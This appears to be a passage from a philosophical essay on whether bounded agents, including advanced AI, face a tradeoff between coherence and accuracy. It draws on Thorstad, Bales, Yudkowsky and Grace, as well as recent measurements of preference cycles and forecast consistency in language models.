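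Accurate people can still be more coherent than inaccurate ones. Zhu, Newall and colleagues found a positive relationship between accuracy and coherence, and explain it with a model in which both increase with the number of examples a person draws. In the commuter's formula, the excess falls from 1/12 with 10 examples to 1/102 with 100. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites a similar finding that superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament, did better than others on tests of coherence. But these findings compare different people, who may differ in knowledge and effort, while Thorstad compares the methods open to one agent, such as different ways of using the same 10 examples.

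### Repairing credences afterwards

An agent could use the more accurate method first and then fix the incoherence. This is the strongest objection to the tradeoff for credences, because Linear Improvement guarantees that the fix will help. The commuter can subtract 1/36 from her separate estimates for early and late and add 1/36 to her estimate for off schedule. This makes her estimates coherent and lowers her expected error from 0.047 to 0.044. Her error is still higher than the joint method's 0.039, but if she can make this fix, she has no reason to stay incoherent.

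Researchers already repair other people's judgments in this way. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 58 students who had given probabilities for linked statements on 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. A computer program replaced each set of answers with the nearest coherent set. When the rules linking the answers involve only addition and subtraction, exactly one coherent set is nearest, and moving to it always improves accuracy.

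The agent can also repair its credences a few at a time. Fixing a few linked credences in this way makes them more accurate however the world turns out and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole set is therefore certain to be more accurate, and by Dominance-to-Coherence it is also less incoherent.

Making credences coherent can take a lot of computation. Credences are coherent only if they are a weighted average of the possible worlds, where each world is a consistent way of making every proposition true or false. The commuter's questions involve three worlds, because a bus is early, late or on time. Twenty unrelated propositions have about a million, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. Some methods avoid listing all the worlds, but there is good reason to think no method is quick in every case.

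Suppose an agent has credence 1 in each of several hundred conditions on a seating plan, such as "Ann is at table 1 or Bob is at table 2". Its credences are coherent only if some plan meets all the conditions. Working out whether such a plan exists is a case of the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of that problem quickly. Checking whether credences are coherent, known as probabilistic satisfiability, is at least as hard because it includes cases like the seating plan. Full repair, which means finding the nearest coherent credences, is at least as hard as checking, because an agent that could always do it could check its credences by seeing whether the repair changed them.

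These are worst cases, and many real sets of credences would be easier to repair. But an agent with thousands of opinions also has to notice which of them are linked, so it can reasonably make the easy repairs and leave the rest. The tradeoff for credences therefore depends on effort being limited. The most accurate method an agent has the resources to use may leave some incoherence that a cruder method would avoid, but an agent with unlimited effort could repair all its incoherence and become more accurate by doing so.

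Removing incoherence is riskier for yes-or-no judgments because it can make them less accurate. Suppose the three cities, from largest to smallest, are A, B and C. The person with the cycle has two judgments right and would get all three right by reversing the judgment that C is larger than A. Reversing either of the others would also remove the cycle, but would leave only one judgment right.

### Coherence requirements for bounded agents

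Thorstad accepts that unbounded agents ought to be coherent, or nearly so. Philosophers' disagreement about these agents is mostly over why. Some treat coherence as a basic requirement of rationality, while others, such as Niko Kolodny, think it follows from other requirements, such as believing what the evidence supports. For bounded agents, philosophers also disagree about what the agents should do. If there is a tradeoff, a rule that bounded agents should be as coherent as their limits allow would sometimes require them to accept worse judgments and decisions. Thorstad sees three options for people who want to defend coherence requirements.

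One response is to keep the rule but treat it as a requirement of structural rationality, which concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. The drawback is that agents who break the rule may be doing exactly what they ought to do, and may even deserve praise. *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (2024) similarly concludes that, given our imperfections, structural irrationality can be our best option. It adds that theories of structural rationality shouldn't always ignore other norms, such as responding to reasons.

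Defenders could instead insist that agents ought to pursue coherence no matter what else they must give up. They would then have to answer a harder version of Kolodny's 2005 question, "Why be rational?" It is difficult to see what could justify choosing coherence over ways of thinking that lead to more accurate judgments and better decisions.

The remaining option is to let accuracy and decision quality count toward what rationality requires. This means giving up the rule that bounded agents should be as coherent as possible. Its defenders would also need to explain how much accuracy an agent should give up for a gain in coherence, and why accuracy shouldn't always take priority. If an agent's incoherent beliefs come from the best methods available to it, so that thinking in any other way would have been irrational, it may not deserve criticism in any sense.

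A referee suggested to Thorstad that agents could first choose a broad class of methods and then carry them out as coherently as possible. He is open to giving coherence more weight at the second stage, but suspects that giving it complete priority would be too strong. For credences, Linear Improvement supports the referee's suggestion wherever incoherence takes little effort to repair, because moving to the nearest coherent set improves accuracy.

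## Does the tradeoff apply to advanced AI?

An agent that could make unlimited effort could repair all its incoherence, and AI systems may have far more computation available for this than any person has. Even so, Bales doubts Avoidance, the premise that AGI will not have exploitable preferences. He accepts that making a system capable will probably also make it less exploitable, but he expects the drawbacks of removing every exploitable preference to outweigh the benefits.

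### Bales's case against Avoidance

A more intelligent agent can usually represent the world in more detail and have preferences that respond to more of that detail. This helps it act well, but more preferences then have to be consistent with each other, and inconsistencies are harder to notice. Bales, who cites Thorstad for this point, treats it and the comparison between humans and simpler animals as suggestive but not decisive.

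He also points to institutions that survive fierce competition despite being exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each of them can have transitive preferences, but majority voting gives the board cyclic ones. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

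Cyclic preferences are only a problem if they lead to actual losses. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them, and have something to trade. An AI with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, can't be exploited through them by people who can't get the mineral. Even without an exploiter, an agent can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, but guarding against that only requires fixing the cycles that are likely to come up. Perfectly coherent preferences also don't protect an agent from the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, such as lying, trading on better information, and making threats. However, Bales notes that exploitation might be easier if an adversary obtained an AI's source code, though he doesn't explore this.

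Coherence also has drawbacks. Making a system coherent takes effort that developers could spend on something else, such as improving its reasoning about financial markets, which might prevent bigger losses. Explicitly maximizing expected utility takes an unmanageable amount of computation if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world. The agent can group states together, which loses detail, or approximate, which still takes computation. A stranger problem arises if an AGI with cyclic preferences trains its own successor. Say it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A transitive successor must lack at least one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A, which the original AGI would see as paying to make things worse.

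Bales therefore settles on a weaker version of Avoidance, in which AGI will be under pressure to become more coherent mainly in situations it is likely to face, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. It might act like an expected utility maximizer in most of its dealings with humans but not in every possible situation. This conclusion rests on his judgment about whether the costs or the benefits are larger, since he doesn't put numbers on either.

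Most of the costs he lists would only weaken the push toward coherence, while Thorstad's tradeoff could sometimes reverse it.

Thorstad hasn't developed this point much himself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the argument that AI will seek power because power helps with a wide range of goals. He mentions that many versions of the argument assume that AI systems optimize goals, often in something like the sense of maximizing expected utility, an assumption he says "may not be obvious". But he cites Bales for this doubt and then pursues other objections.

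### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a web page that Bales attributes to him and dates to 2015. He grants there that perfect coherence requires more resources than bounded agents have. In his example, A is a theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove A. An agent asked how likely A is may not see a proof and might answer 0.3. If it is then asked how likely it is that A and B are both true, the mention of B may suggest a proof, and the agent might answer 0.6. But A and B can't both be true unless A is true, so the second probability should never be higher than the first.

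Yudkowsky considers two claims that might still hold despite this concession. The first is that advanced agents will strictly obey some theory of rationality designed for bounded agents. He finds this plausible but can't say what the theory would be, so he relies on the second, that humans won't be able to foresee any large violation of coherence in an advanced agent. He argues that the agent can also find any violation simple enough for humans to predict, and can easily remove it, and that a violation big enough for humans to care about probably does enough damage to be worth removing.

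This prediction is much weaker than Avoidance, since it allows any number of violations that are small or hard to foresee. Yudkowsky also lists ways it could fail. Some predictable violations might do no damage, so the agent would have no reason to remove them. Developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on huge amounts of computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered. He concludes that a plan for developing AI safely shouldn't depend on the AI becoming coherent unless the plan has further safeguards.

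Yudkowsky and Bales are therefore closer than they seem, since both expect AI to lose the kinds of incoherence that people could easily exploit. Thorstad's tradeoff raises the possibility that a large and foreseeable violation of coherence would persist because removing it would make the agent's decisions worse.

### The car buyer as a money pump

Yudkowsky illustrates the damage circular preferences can do with someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, this person pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less.

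The same thing can happen to Thorstad's car buyer, who prefers B to C, A to B and C to A. Suppose she owns C, and a dealer offers to swap cars for the difference in price plus a $50 fee. She swaps C for B, B for A and A for C. The price differences cancel out, so she ends up with the car she started with and $150 less. The dealer could charge almost $200 per swap without changing her choices.

She can stop the loop by adding a rule that she never pays to return to a car she has given up. She then swaps C for B and B for A but refuses to swap A for C. The rule limits her fees to $100 but doesn't change how she compares cars, so her preferences still form a cycle.

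Bales can point out that the agent with cyclic preferences escaped the money pump without becoming coherent. Yudkowsky can reply that this fits his prediction, since a human would have foreseen the loss and it was easy to prevent. A human can still foresee the cycle in her preferences, but Yudkowsky allows for predictable violations of coherence that do no damage.

Her cycle can still leave her worse off. Suppose she would pay $600 for each extra safety star, which makes A the best car for her. If she starts with C, the swaps leave her with A and $500 better off after paying $100 in fees. But if she starts with A, she swaps it for C and then swaps C for B, and the new rule stops her from getting A back. She ends up with a car worth $500 less to her, and she has paid $100 in fees.

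A capable AI could instead give each car a total score, which would remove both the cycle and the bad swaps, so the example doesn't show that an advanced agent would stay incoherent. A better example would have so many interacting features that the agent didn't have enough computation to score every option well, and a crude score would lead to worse choices than an incoherent shortcut. Someone who knew the shortcut might then need to find only one set of options that produced a cycle, while the agent would have to remove every cycle to become coherent. Yudkowsky is probably right that the agent could find any cycle that a human could find, but removing them all might still take a lot of computation.

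Thornley instead objects that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid losses like these. For example, an agent that can't rank some pairs of options can avoid these losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Coherence arguments could matter even if they don't prove that AI will be coherent. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments describe an incentive toward coherence, which can act in three ways. Agents may correct incoherence in their own preferences, the people or processes that produce agents may make them more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

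In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade added. This might have been the assistant's goal, but if it was trying to get good value, it has a reason to change how it makes these choices.

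Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the incentive is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans coherent, though she notes that computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), which she mainly wrote, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the problem, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, be motivated by that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. The incentive may be too weak to matter in many cases.

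This is compatible with Bales's conclusion. Becoming more coherent improves the assistant's decisions in the gym example, but it would make them worse where Thorstad's tradeoff applies. Whether the overall pressure is toward or away from coherence depends on how often each situation occurs, which neither Grace nor Thorstad estimates.

### Coherence over long tasks

Another reply is that long tasks require coherence regardless of how the AI model works internally. A project that lasts for months may involve thousands of actions that must all serve the same end, and a system that kept changing its goal would never finish. On this view, the whole process has to be coherent, including the model's notes, its tools, and any other models that check its work. A version of this argument appears in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong forum post about research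 from the AI company Anthropic. The commenter adds that AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems that can complete such tasks.

Long tasks probably require a process that keeps working toward the same end, but this is different from having transitive preferences. To finish a project, a system mainly has to avoid undoing its own work, which is similar to the car buyer's rule against going back. A company whose board votes in cycles can still build a bridge if it doesn't keep reopening old decisions. Another commenter similarly suggests that Google is less well coordinated now than when it had fewer than 10 employees, even though it can do far more.

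The reply therefore does little to show that the model itself will maximize expected utility, but it does limit how reassuring Thorstad's tradeoff can be. An AI system that is dangerous because it steadily pursues a harmful goal could still be dangerous if the model inside it had some cyclic preferences.

### More computation

More computation makes incoherence easier to repair, but it also lets a system form more opinions and consider more options. Each additional unrelated proposition that a system assigns a credence to doubles the number of possible worlds. If the system checked its coherence by listing every possible world, a million times as much computation would let it handle only about 20 more propositions.

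Preferences can be easier to keep coherent, because scoring every option prevents cycles however many options there are. It is harder to make the scores reflect everything the agent cares about. Extra computation can improve the scores, but the agent could also use it to consider more features and possible outcomes, which makes good scores harder to calculate. So a powerful AI could easily avoid the mistakes humans make about cars and still rely on incoherent shortcuts for problems that humans can't handle.

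### Measurements of current systems

Researchers have measured the coherence of current AI models, but they use the word in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make consistent mistakes. They generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias reflects how wrong the model's average answer is, and variance reflects how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

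The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and coding. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini, however, reduced the variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models.

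The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure is a poor guide to whether an AI could competently pursue a harmful goal. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its very small error is variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The paper's team agreed in a reply that the term "coherence" had caused confusion. The measure doesn't test whether preferences are transitive or credences obey the probability axioms, so it has little bearing on Thorstad's claim.

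*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for cyclic preferences. The models were given 900 pairs of questions and had to choose one question from each pair to answer. More capable models were less likely to have cycles among three randomly chosen questions (correlation −0.67). Without the models that strongly favored an option because of its position in the prompt, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

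These results count against the idea that greater capability generally makes AI less coherent. However, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a stricter test, which checked whether models ever became less likely to choose an option as that option improved. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family weren't consistently more coherent on this test, though reasoning helped. Neither study shows whether the more coherent choices were better.

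Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared coherence with accuracy. They asked forecasters built on eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, for the probabilities of linked events and checked the answers against 10 rules. The probabilities o1-mini gave for an event happening and not happening should have added up to 1, but more than half the time they were at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6. Forecasters that were more consistent overall also tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of consistency. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

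Paleka and colleagues also tried to make one model, GPT-4o mini, more consistent. Their program asked it linked questions, adjusted the answers to fit together, and kept the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. This is compatible with the Linear Improvement theorem, which guarantees greater accuracy across a whole set of linked answers but not for each answer.

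That experiment comes closest to testing the tradeoff because it compares different methods using the same model. But it shows only that greater coherence didn't reliably improve accuracy, while Thorstad claims that the more coherent method is often less accurate. A direct test would give one model a fixed amount of computation, have it answer the same linked questions by several methods, and measure each method's accuracy and coherence.
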